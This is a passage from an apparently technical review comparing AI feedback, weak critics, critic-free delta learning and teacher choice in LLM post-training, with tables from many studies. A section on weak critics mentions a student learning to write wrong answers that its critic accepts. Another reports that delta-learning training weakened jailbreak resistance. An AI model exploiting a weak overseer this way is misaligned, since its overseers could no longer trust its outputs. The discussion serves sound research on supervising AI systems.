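$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)-\nabla\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the student's parameters would have to move to raise the quantity after it. When β is small the margin stays near zero, and σ(−*m*) is close to one half. Now suppose that the GPT-4 answer is always the chosen one and that the student has just written the rejected one. The student's probabilities over all possible answers must add up to one, so any change that raises some of them lowers others. Averaged over answers that the student itself writes, the second term in the brackets is therefore exactly zero. What remains is

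$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

This is the SFT gradient on the chosen answers, multiplied by β/2. Pan and colleagues prove a version of this result that includes the smaller terms, one of which pulls the student back toward its starting point. They also tested it by training one copy of their student with more SFT on the best answers to a set of prompts, and another copy with DPO, using the same answers as chosen and fresh student answers as rejected.

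| Source of prompts | Before | More SFT | DPO with fresh rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant 2 | 12.7% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 12.7% | 35.8% | 37.6% |

In the experiment with GPT-4 as both teacher and critic, the student therefore imitated 4,600 GPT-4 answers by SFT and then most of the other 41,400 by something close to SFT. The comparison student received the same GPT-4 text and imitated all 46,000 answers by SFT. The mathematics predicts roughly the similar scores they got, whether or not GPT-4's judgement would be useful in a design that depended on it.

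The match is not exact. Sharma and colleagues collected the student's answers once, before DPO began, so the cancellation weakens as the student moves away from the model that wrote them. GPT-4 must also have sometimes preferred the student's answer, and those labels did carry information.

A cleaner test would take both answers from a student that had already imitated GPT-4. GPT-4 would then judge between answers of similar quality, and the student could improve only through those judgements. According to Ecosyste.ms, the released code supports such pairs. The researchers avoided them because training on them produced weaker students. That is a fair defense of the practical conclusion, but it does not show that the critic's judgement has no value for a strong student, because the better-performing design hardly used that judgement.

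The 14-point gain of the students with a weak teacher may overstate the effect of GPT-4's labels. Their pairs set a GPT-3.5 answer against a student answer, and a student can improve from such pairs without a critic. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) took the SFT version of Zephyr and trained it to always prefer the dataset's answer to its own, using 50,000 UltraChat dialogues it had already been fine-tuned on. The training ran for several rounds, with new student answers in each. The model's average on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, comparable to a model trained on 62,000 additional preference pairs. More SFT on the same dialogues had brought no improvement or had made the model worse.

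Chen and colleagues used different benchmarks and longer training, so their result does not show how many of Mistral 7B's 14 points came from GPT-4's judgement. It does show that Sharma and colleagues could have measured what GPT-4's labels added by including a control that marked the GPT-3.5 answer as chosen in every pair.

This result is in some tension with the derivation above, which implies that training a model to prefer a fixed answer to its own should be little more than SFT. The most likely explanation is that the student's answers stay fixed during each round while the student changes, so the effects of lowering their probability no longer average out to zero. If so, the contrast between the two answers has its own effect, separate from the teacher's text and the critic's opinion.

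### The critic that was always strong

Sharma and colleagues hypothesize from their experiments that AI feedback is effective when the teacher is worse than the critic. But every critic in the study was strong. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the teacher closed the capability gap and also gave the student a much better starting point, and either change could have made the gain from AI feedback disappear.

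If the gains depend on the gap between teacher and critic, GPT-3.5 feedback should do little for a student that has imitated GPT-3.5. If they depend on a poor starting point, even a mediocre critic should help that student, because the student has so many obvious faults to correct. Under the first explanation, a critic well above GPT-4 would also bring back the gains for a student of GPT-4, while under the second those gains would stay small, at least until students were far behind what newer models could write. The study included neither a GPT-3.5 critic nor one stronger than GPT-4.

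*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) reports experiments that help separate the effect of a weak teacher from that of a strong critic. Small models wrote demonstrations for larger ones in mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, and the critics were trained from the same small models. After SFT on these unreliable demonstrations, the students had plenty of room to improve, but DPO with the unreliable critic added little or nothing and sometimes made them worse. A poor starting point was therefore not enough to make DPO useful, at least when the critic was poor too.

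On grade-school mathematics, Ye and colleagues also tried a perfect critic that checked each answer against the known solution. DPO then improved both the student that had imitated the unreliable demonstrations and the one that had imitated only the correct ones. The second student's improvement is evidence against a general rule that feedback adds nothing after good demonstrations. But a critic with the answer key has more information than any model judging a chat reply, and the correct solutions came from a small model rather than the strongest one available. The result shows that feedback can help after decent demonstrations when the critic has information that the demonstrations lack, which is itself a kind of gap between critic and teacher.

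A more recent experiment changed one role at a time. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) describes a student that writes its own prompts, answers and grading criteria, then trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. In the paper, "teacher" means any stronger outside model, including one that grades. When a stronger model did the grading, the student performed about as well as with the original method. When the stronger model wrote the answers for the pairs, the student performed worse. When the student instead imitated the stronger model's best answers by SFT, it performed slightly better than with the original method.

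The first result counts against the capability gap as a full explanation, since a stronger critic alone brought no clear benefit. The researchers think this is because each pair contrasted the best-scoring answer with the worst, and even the student usually ranked the two correctly. They suspect a better critic would matter more for methods that learn from every score. The other two results are consistent with Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that a strong model can be more useful as a source of demonstrations. They also show that DPO and SFT on the same strong model's answers can have opposite effects, so the near-equivalence in the previous derivation should not be assumed to hold for every recipe.

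Length limits could also have shifted the results. The researchers cut each prompt to 256 tokens, and cut the answer so that prompt and answer together stayed within 512, so long answers stopped in the middle. If GPT-4 and Claude wrote longer answers than GPT-3.5, they lost more of their text, and the study may understate the benefit of imitating them. The limit could just as well have hidden an advantage of feedback, such as keeping a long answer organized to the end. We can't tell from the study which effect was larger, and its results are most reliable for short answers to single questions.

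### How far the claim reaches

The paper's abstract attributes the improvements from the feedback stage "virtually entirely" to the use of a weaker teacher. The caption to the first chart attributes them "partly" to it, and the discussion uses similar wording. The milder claim fits the evidence better, because the experiments show that strong demonstrations can replace strong feedback but do not establish that the gap between teacher and critic is why feedback worked.

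*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a survey, presents the study as questioning whether the reinforcement learning step is needed at all. That goes further than Sharma and colleagues, who questioned whether the added complexity was worth it. They call their own claim limited, and say only that replacing people with AI models in a pipeline designed for human feedback may give worse results and cost more than necessary. They expect AI feedback to be promising when the candidate answers include good ones and the labels are accurate. They reach the same conditions with a simplified mathematical model in which the student never writes an answer as good as the teacher's.

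They also warn against applying the result to human feedback, whose benefits other studies had documented well, since people's labels can reflect a higher standard than their demonstrations. The experiments did not cover safety either, as all the win rates measure how well a student follows ordinary instructions. The final version of the paper adds a point missing from Sharma and colleagues' first version of February 2024, that alignment has broader goals and AI feedback could be a cheap, automatic way to produce safe behavior. A second stage could succeed in teaching a student to refuse dangerous requests without improving its AlpacaEval results.

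The paper's main recommendation, to update demonstration datasets whenever better models appear, holds despite the doubts about mechanism. Students that imitate newer answers are better, as the GPT-4 and Claude runs show. Researchers also need up-to-date demonstrations to test a new feedback method fairly, because a method that adds ten points to a student of an outdated teacher may add nothing to a student of a current one. The paper cites GPT4-LLM, a dataset of GPT-4 answers from 2023, as an early step in that direction.

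## Experiments with a weaker critic, or with none

Sharma and colleagues used only strong critics, so their experiments could not show whether AI feedback works without one. Other researchers have trained students on judgements from models no more capable than the student, and some have used no judgements at all. If such students still improve, a gap between critic and teacher cannot be the only reason AI feedback works.

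### A critic the size of the student

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) trained Extra-Small (XS), the smallest PaLM 2 model, to summarize Reddit posts. This student first imitated summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. A critic then chose between pairs of summaries, and the student trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to those choices. The critic was PaLM 2 Large in one run and an XS model in another. The researchers also trained a general instruction-tuned XS model for helpful conversation.

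A further variant used no reward model. The XS critic read each new answer during training and assigned a probability to every score from 1 to 10. The average score, weighted by those probabilities, was the reward. People then compared each trained student with the model it started from.

| Task | Critic | Share of comparisons the student won |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | PaLM 2 Large, through a reward model | 71% |
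| Summaries | PaLM 2 XS, through a reward model | 68% |
| Summaries | PaLM 2 XS, scoring directly | 74% |
| Conversation | PaLM 2 Large, through a reward model | 63% |
| Conversation | The student's own starting checkpoint, scoring directly | 66% |

The three-point difference between the large and small critics is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). People judged the answers, so a student could not win merely by matching its critic's preferences. Students trained on feedback wrote longer answers, but those trained with the large critic still did better after the researchers corrected for length.

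On summary pairs where human annotators had been confident, the large critic agreed with them 78.0% of the time and the small one 62.7%; chance agreement would be 50%. A simple model explains how the small critic can still do nearly as well in training. Suppose a critic picks the better answer with probability *p* and errs at random. Over many pairs, its right and wrong labels partly cancel, leaving an average training signal toward the better answer that is proportional to 2*p* − 1, or 0.56 for the large critic and 0.25 for the small one. The small critic's signal is weaker but still favors the better answer, so a reward model fitted to enough pairs can recover the same ranking.

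Errors that follow a pattern do not cancel out. The small critic was more likely to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. The critic's accuracy also matters. In a separate comparison of two students, the one trained on labels that agreed more closely with people's judgments won significantly more often.

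The student had imitated summaries written by Reddit users, which were not good. People preferred the summaries of the student trained with the large critic 79% of the time. A small critic may well recognize a better summary than one a Reddit user wrote hastily, so feedback may only have repaired poor demonstrations in the summarization experiment. The conversation result is harder to explain that way. In that experiment, the critic and the starting student were the same checkpoint, or saved copy of a model, so no more capable model took part in the feedback stage.

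### Small critics that began with human labels

*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) tests a much smaller critic, which the title calls a "teacher". The data came from Anthropic's public collection of conversations in which people had marked the better of two replies. Tao and Li used DPO to train the critic, Meta's OPT-125M (125 million parameters), on part of the human labels, then had it label the remaining pairs. For each reply, they measured how much DPO training had raised its probability under the critic, and took the reply with the larger increase as the critic's choice. The student first imitated the chosen replies and then trained on the pairs with DPO.

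Students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters did about as well when trained on the weak critic's labels as on human ones, or better, according to a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts, they won about half their comparisons with students trained on human labels. Tao and Li then tried OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 as critics for one student, OPT-1.3B. The first three gave nearly the same result, and training with GPT-4's labels sometimes gave a worse result than training with OPT-125M's.

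A critic's strength may still make a difference. The three smaller critics had been trained on human labels from the same collection, while GPT-4 was only prompted, so the critics differed in training as well as strength. OPT-1.3B may also have been too weak a student to benefit from better labels, as Llama 7B seems to have been in the experiments of Sharma and colleagues. And the critic's choices served as both demonstrations and preference labels, so changing the critic also changed which of the teacher's text was used for demonstrations.

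That double use also explains an odd result. The critic, OPT-125M, agreed with the human labels on 60.6% of pairs. When Tao and Li trained a student only on pairs where the critic contradicted people, its average reward still rose from about 2.2 to 4.0, compared with 4.8 when they used all the pairs. But the starting score came from a model with no fine-tuning, while the student had first imitated tens of thousands of sensible replies. The replies that people rejected were mostly reasonable too, so imitation alone could have produced much of the gain.

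Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, made better use of such critics by taking their confidence into account. Their critic gives each answer a score, and each pair's DPO loss is multiplied by

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the critic's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. A lead of 0.2 points gives a pair a weight of 0.10, and a lead of three points gives it 0.91. The near-ties, where a weak critic is little better than a guess, therefore hardly count. With critics of 125 million or 500 million parameters, trained on 30% of the human labels, the weighted method matched or beat human labels on the remaining pairs in most tests.

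The advantage of the weighted labels over human ones was smaller for larger students, most clearly among Alibaba's open Qwen models. On Anthropic's conversations, a 1.5B student beat its SFT version 63.3% of the time when trained on the weighted labels and 53.4% when trained on human ones. For a 14B student, the figures were 80.6% and 78.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The critics' low agreement with human annotators makes these comparisons with human labels less impressive. When Afzali and colleagues trained critics by Tao and Li's recipe, the critics matched the human labels on only about 52% of the conversation pairs, barely above chance. Students trained on the critics' labels still did about as well as students trained on the human ones. The critics may have been picking up qualities that the evaluating reward model scores highly and the annotators did not care about.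 The baseline could also explain the result. Each student's score is its win rate over an SFT model, and the text that model imitated depended on the critic's choices. If each student was compared with its own SFT version, as the description suggests, a critic that picked worse demonstrations also gave its student a weaker baseline to beat.

### Weaker models that write criticism

A weak model can also comment on an answer instead of choosing between two. Pan, Phang and colleagues found in *Generate-Feedback-Refine* that, for programming tasks, weaker models' written feedback was sometimes as useful as that of stronger ones. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a student on such comments. The student was Phi-4, a 14B model from Microsoft, and its 3.8B sibling wrote the comments. They call the smaller model a "critic", but elsewhere in this report a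 critic is a model that picks a winner.

Phi-4 answered a question, read a comment on its answer and revised it. Training then taught the model to assign, without seeing the comment, the token probabilities it would assign with the comment in view. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions such as a required format, rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. In a second experiment, a 1.7B Qwen model commented on the answers of a 4B Qwen student. Over ten rounds of training, the student's score on 121 graduate-level science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% and ended at 39.3%.

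The researchers kept a comment only if the revised answer was correct, so the weak model was not the only source of supervision. Some of the benefit may also have come from a second try. Before any training, they gave Phi-4 sixteen attempts at each IFEval prompt and counted a success if any attempt passed. It succeeded on 77.8% of prompts without comments, on 90.8% with comments, and on 88.0% when the researchers deliberately reused a comment that had spoiled a good answer. On science questions, the bad comments eliminated the whole gain. The quality of criticism evidently matters more when the answer depends on a definite fact.

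### What a weak critic can supervise

People hope to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, and training a larger student with a small critic is a way to practise this. These experiments are encouraging about one part of the problem, because learning from a critic's choices does not by itself give the student the critic's limits. The student can already write good answers, so the labels only need to favour them on average.

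But the tasks were mostly summaries and everyday conversation, where a bad answer is usually easy to recognize. Ye and colleagues used unreliable critics to judge mathematics and database queries, and DPO produced little or no improvement. A model that cannot follow a proof may not be able to tell a wrong one from a right one. The critic's errors are then systematic, so more labels do not average them out, and the student may learn to write wrong answers that the critic accepts.

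Close comparisons are another difficulty. Tao and Li asked GPT-4 to judge each pair of responses ten times. On average, 84% of its answers favored the same response when OPT-125M and people had agreed about the pair, compared with 66% when they had disagreed. Two answers from a strong student will often be close in this way. Weighting by confidence protects against a critic's errors only when its confidence is low. The small critics in all three of these projects also relied on human labels or correct answers, which would not be available for work that nobody can check.

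### Preferring a small model's answers to a smaller one's

Geng and colleagues removed the critic. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a student can improve from pairs of mediocre answers, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. The student learns the direction from worse to better from the difference in quality (the "delta"), and it may continue in that direction past the better answer.

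The first experiment used a quality that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote an average of 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
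| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the student's number of headings toward the number in the demonstrations. Preference training raised it far beyond anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. The result supports the hypothesis but is also a warning, since a preference pair doesn't specify where the student should stop.

The large experiment began with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8B Tülu 3 model before preference training. Geng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answer each prompt in the Tülu 3 preference data, and always marked the 3B model's answer as chosen. No model judged the pairs, so all 264,806 labels rest only on the fact that the larger model is usually better.

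| Model | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the student | 57.2 |
| Student after DPO, Qwen 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Student after DPO, Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Student after DPO, Qwen 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Student after DPO, same Qwen pairs relabelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Student after DPO, original Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o as critic | 63.0 |

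A student that had imitated GPT-4o gained six points when trained on answers from a model no better than itself. The original data, with answers from models as large as 72B and labels from GPT-4o, produced no larger gain. On OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another model from the Allen Institute, the Qwen pairs raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the developers' own judge-labelled data.

GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, so replacing the rule's labels with GPT-4o's changed about one in five. The average score fell by half a point. The relabelled data also did worse on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, probably because GPT-4o tends to pick longer answers and the trained model learned to write them. So a strong critic adds very little when a rule already orders most pairs correctly. GPT-4o could still help with pairs where nobody knows beforehand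 which model wrote the better answer.

SFT on answers from Qwen models weaker than the student made it worse, while SFT on stronger models' answers helped more as the models got stronger. Yet even SFT on Qwen 2.5 72B's answers helped less than DPO with the 3B model's answers as the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues note in a footnote that Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained to imitate answers from people and GPT-4o, so further imitation may have had little to add.

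### How large the difference has to be

To test how the quality delta affects training, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always preferring the larger model's answers. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5, for measurement only. Students improved more as the average difference between chosen and rejected answers grew, up to about 0.55 points, after which larger differences brought no further gain. The difference is above that level in both the 3B-over-1.5B pairs and the original Tülu 3 data. This would explain why students trained on either did equally well, even though the chosen answers averaged 4.44 in the Tülu 3 data and only 3.98 in the 3B-over-1.5B pairs.

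The quality of the chosen answers mattered even when they were below the student's own level. When Qwen 1.5B wrote the chosen answers, the student gained less than the quality delta alone would predict. This reduces the apparent conflict with Pan, Cai and colleagues, whose DPO experiments found that better chosen answers matter a great deal. They used AlpacaEval, where Geng and colleagues also saw a large effect. The student reached 15.8% with chosen answers from Qwen 1.5B and 36.1% with those from Qwen 3B.

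Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. Both used Qwen 72B's answers as the preferred ones, with the rejected answers coming from Qwen 32B in one and Qwen 14B in the other. During training, the student became less likely to write either answer. This can happen under DPO because the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, which also widens when both become less likely and the rejected one falls faster. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both answers are much better than the student's own, this teaches the student to avoid good writing, so a pair of excellent answers can be worse training material than a pair of mediocre ones.

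A larger model also isn't necessarily better in every respect. After training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, the student's average on six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5, compared with 87.3 after training on the original Tülu 3 data. Nearly all of the drop came from weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests. Qwen 3B itself resists jailbreaks less well than Qwen 1.5B, so training on the pairs probably made the student less resistant too.

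### Olmo 3, and a study that found almost no gain

The Allen Institute used the method in a major release within months. Its developers built the critic-free preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think by always preferring Qwen3 32B's answers to Qwen3 0.6B's. Qwen3 32B is in about the same class as QwQ-32B, one of the student's teachers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 developers also found that pairs labelled by a judge and pairs labelled by model size complemented each other.

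Curci and colleagues themselves got much poorer results. They started with the preference data for a small model, OLMo2-1B-SFT. In that data, an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of one larger and one smaller model from the same family, and tried five such pairs. The figures below are changes in average benchmark score, in percentage points.

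| Student | Judge-ranked data from many models | Average of five single model pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | Not tested |

Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in habits as well as in quality. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. If the models answer independently, a rule that looks only for that feature, and guesses when both answers have it or neither does, finds the chosen answer with a probability of

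$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

If one model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the other 30%, a rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, is right on 75% of pairs. More data from the same two models does not help, because the new pairs carry the same association. A student can lower its DPO loss by using more bullet points without writing better answers.

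The data contained such shortcuts. Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters. In the judge-ranked data, the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length, but on mathematics problems a simple classifier could often tell the models apart by formatting alone. During training, students learned to tell chosen from rejected answers far more reliably on single-pair data than on judge-ranked data, but their benchmark scores were not correspondingly higher.

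Curci and colleagues then drew answers from nine models, grouped into three tiers by benchmark results, and always preferred the higher tier. Three of the four students did better than with single pairs. Because the nine models were roughly those behind the original data, the remaining difference from the results on that data is the closest available estimate of the judge's contribution. It ranges from about half a point for Mistral 7B to two points for Qwen1.5 4B. The estimate is crude because the two datasets also differ in how they pair the models, but it suggests that a critic that reads every pair helps when the answers come from a mixed pool.

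### Where the two delta learning studies part

The sharpest disagreement concerns two students from the same family, OLMo 2, both taken after SFT and before preference training. Both research groups tested them on instruction-following, truthfulness and two kinds of mathematics, though not with identical versions of the tests. Averaged over those four, the gains were:

| Student | Judge-ranked data | Single model pairs |
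|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT, Geng and colleagues | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| OLMo2-1B-SFT, Curci and colleagues | +4.8 | −0.1 |

The choice of benchmarks therefore cannot explain much of the gap. A single lucky pairing cannot explain it either, since Geng and colleagues had good results with most of their 21 pairings. The size of the student might explain it, because a 1B model may learn surface habits where a 7B model learns the substance, but neither group trained both sizes on the same pairs.

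The pairs themselves are a more likely cause. In the best data of Geng and colleagues, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777). They suspect that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. A student benefits from learning to avoid such repetition. Curci and colleagues discarded every answer that reached the limit, so their students had no such examples to learn from. In three of their five combinations, the larger model also usually wrote longer answers.

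Rejected answers that were too good cannot explain the losses in general, because Qwen2 1.5B did best with the OLMo pairs. The explanation does fit the results for OLMo2-1B-SFT. That model got worse with the three combinations whose rejected answers came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct or Gemma 2 9B, both much better than it at grade-school mathematics, and improved slightly with the two whose rejected answers came from Qwen3 0.6B.

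Curci and colleagues found that the learning rates suited to the judge-ranked data often damaged students trained on the single-pair data, where the best results frequently came from rates a tenth as high. Some of the changes near zero may have occurred because training barely altered the students.

### Does feedback add little after strong demonstrations?

Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained six points, while Sharma and colleagues found that feedback added almost nothing once GPT-4 had written the demonstrations. The two experiments differ in almost every part, so these results may not contradict each other.

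| | Sharma and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Open base models such as Mistral 7B | Tülu-3-8B-SFT |
| Demonstrations before feedback | 4,600 answers from GPT-4 | About 939,000, from GPT-4o, other models and people |
| Chosen answer | Probably GPT-4's in most pairs | Qwen 2.5 3B's |
| Rejected answer | Probably the student's in most pairs | Qwen 2.5 1.5B's |
| Evaluation | Win rate on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 | 11 benchmarks, including mathematics and code |
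| Alternative to feedback | Imitating 41,400 more GPT-4 answers | Imitating Qwen answers |

The most important difference is in the last row, which shows the alternative to feedback. Sharma and colleagues started from a student that had seen only a few thousand GPT-4 answers, and asked whether GPT-4's feedback would help it more than the same number of new GPT-4 answers. Geng and colleagues started from a student that had imitated nearly a million demonstrations, at a point where more answers, even from a 72B model, could help little. Feedback can therefore do worse than the alternative in the first study and better in the second without contradiction. The amount of imitation doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because Sharma and colleagues found that Llama 7B's win rate hardly rose after the first few thousand demonstrations, and feedback still helped little on that test.

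The way the pairs were built is another part of the explanation. In Sharma and colleagues' design, DPO acted much like SFT because the student itself had written the rejected answers, so the push away from them roughly averaged out to zero. In the Qwen pairs, another model wrote the rejected answers, so the push does not average out. If DPO had amounted to SFT on Qwen 3B's answers, it would have helped the student little or not at all, since Qwen 3B was no better than the student. The gain must have come from the contrast between the two models. Geng and colleagues prove, in a simple mathematical setting, that such a contrast can improve a student stronger than both models.

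The choice of benchmarks explains only part of Tülu-3-8B-SFT's gain. Its score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.2% to 36.1%, which accounts for more than a third of the total gain, but without that test it still gained over four points on average. The low starting score shows that a large and expensive set of demonstrations had left this student poor at what Sharma and colleagues measured. "Strong demonstrations" can mean a few thousand chat answers from GPT-4 or a broad mixture meant to teach mathematics, code and safety, and the two leave different things for a second stage to improve.

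So preference training can produce a gain without the capability gap. PaLM 2 XS improved when trained on its own scores, and Tülu-3-8B-SFT improved with no critic. To measure how much a strong critic contributes, it is useful to keep the answers fixed and replace the critic's labels with a simple rule that needs no critic, as Geng and colleagues did. In their data, GPT-4o's labels led to a result half a point lower than the rule's, a difference that could be due to chance. The corresponding control for Zephyr would have preferred the answer from whichever model in the pool was generally stronger, but nobody appears to have run it.

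## Experiments that change only the teacher

One way to close the gap between a weak teacher and a strong critic is to have the strong model write the demonstrations too. This worked for Sharma and colleagues, whose student models learned more from GPT-4's answers than from GPT-3.5's. In later experiments with other models, however, the stronger model was often not the better teacher.

### A 4B teacher in place of a 397B one

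The closest recent test of the pairing comes from a method for training models to solve mathematics problems. In *From Outcomes to Strategies*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write a short outline of its strategy before solving a problem. The outline names the method and the intermediate goals but leaves out the calculations. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, about a hundred times the student's size, wrote the example outlines after reading each problem and its reference solution. They trained the student to imitate 17,467 of these outlines, each followed by the reference solution.

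The large model also shaped the feedback, because it had written or approved all 65,610 pairs of outlines used to train the reward model that scored the student's strategies. The student then trained by reinforcement learning on a mixture of that score and automatic checks of its final answer and format.

The researchers had Qwen3-4B, the student's own starting model, write the outlines and left the feedback unchanged. The average on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 60.24 to 59.66, though two of the scores did not change. Most of the drop came from a benchmark with 40 problems and ten attempts at each, where 329 attempts succeeded instead of 337. A difference of eight attempts in 400 could easily be due to chance.

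The result is limited evidence about weak teachers in general, because only the outlines changed. Both students imitated the same worked solutions, and summarizing a solution is much easier than finding one. A GPT-3.5 teacher, by contrast, wrote the whole answer, including the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues write that the imitation stage sets the output format "rather than improving raw reasoning ability", but their scores suggest that it did more than that, since imitation alone raised the student's average from 46.61 to 58.37, most of the way to the final 60.24. The demonstrations mattered a great deal, almost regardless of who wrote the outlines. The strong critic had little left to improve. Its score made up a fifth of the reward and added about two points.

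### Strong solvers with weak students

When the teacher does write the whole answer, a stronger one can produce a worse student. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 20 models to sets of 100,000 prompts and trained five small base models on them. Gemma 2 9B taught nearly every student better than Gemma 2 27B did, and Llama 3.1 70B taught better than Llama 3.1 405B. In a separate comparison of seven teachers for one 4B student, GPT-4 came last. The student's average win rate was 5.7% with GPT-4, 14.9% with Gemma 2 9B and 16.2% with Qwen2.5 72B.

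The researchers suspect that GPT-4 did badly because its answers were short and the evaluator liked long ones. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-4's student also came last on the test that corrects for it. For the reversals within model families, they propose that small students cannot make good use of text too far from what they would write themselves. They built this idea into a score for choosing a teacher before any training, the compatibility-adjusted reward:

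$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here *r* is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's answers, and *L* is the untrained student's average loss on them, which is high when the student assigns the text low probability. β sets how much the loss counts, and the researchers used 3. If one teacher's answers score 10 with a loss of 0.9, its CAR is 2.7. A teacher whose answers score 9 with a loss of 0.6 has a CAR of 3.2, so it is the better choice.

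CAR ranked the teachers in nearly the same order as their students' results, with an average rank correlation of 0.889, where 1 is a perfect match. But the reward model's score alone, which measures only answer quality, reached 0.871. Compatibility may be a real effect, but accounting for it improved the ranking very little in these data.

A larger reversal appeared among agents that type commands into a computer terminal. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same tasks and kept about 8,100 that all four had solved. They then trained Qwen3 students on each model's recorded sessions.

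| Teacher | Teacher's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Turns per session | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Yang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's advantage to its habit of inspecting files and folders before acting. DeepSeek had already inspected the relevant file or folder before 13.4% of its actions, compared with only 2.5% for Claude. A strong solver can guess correctly what a file contains, but a student that imitates the guessing without that ability will often be wrong.

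Several checks support this explanation. Training on the longest of DeepSeek's successful attempts at a task worked slightly less well than training on the shortest, so longer sessions were not better in themselves. DeepSeek also remained the best teacher when the researchers used only sessions without error messages, so its advantage did not come from showing how to recover from errors. Excluding the turns with relevant inspections from the training loss lowered the 32B student's score from 20.6% to 17.2%, while excluding the same number of random turns lowered it only to 19.1%.

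The design removed one advantage of a strong teacher. It included only tasks that the weakest solver had also completed, so Claude could not contribute solutions to problems that only it could solve. A developer who collects all of a model's successes would get more and harder tasks from Claude.

The most severe failure came from demonstrations to which the student initially assigned low probability. Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 9B Qwen model on solutions to programming problems and tested it on 172 other problems, graded from 0 to 100. Before training, the student assigned a typical probability of about 15% to the tokens in Kimi K3's reasoning, compared with 58% for those in Qwen3.8 Flash's. After training on 1,704 Kimi solutions, the student imitated their terse planning, but only 21.9% of its programs compiled and its average score was 0.33.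 After training on 1,110 Flash solutions, 69.1% compiled and the average score was 6.88. The student also made three passes over the Flash data but only one over the Kimi data.

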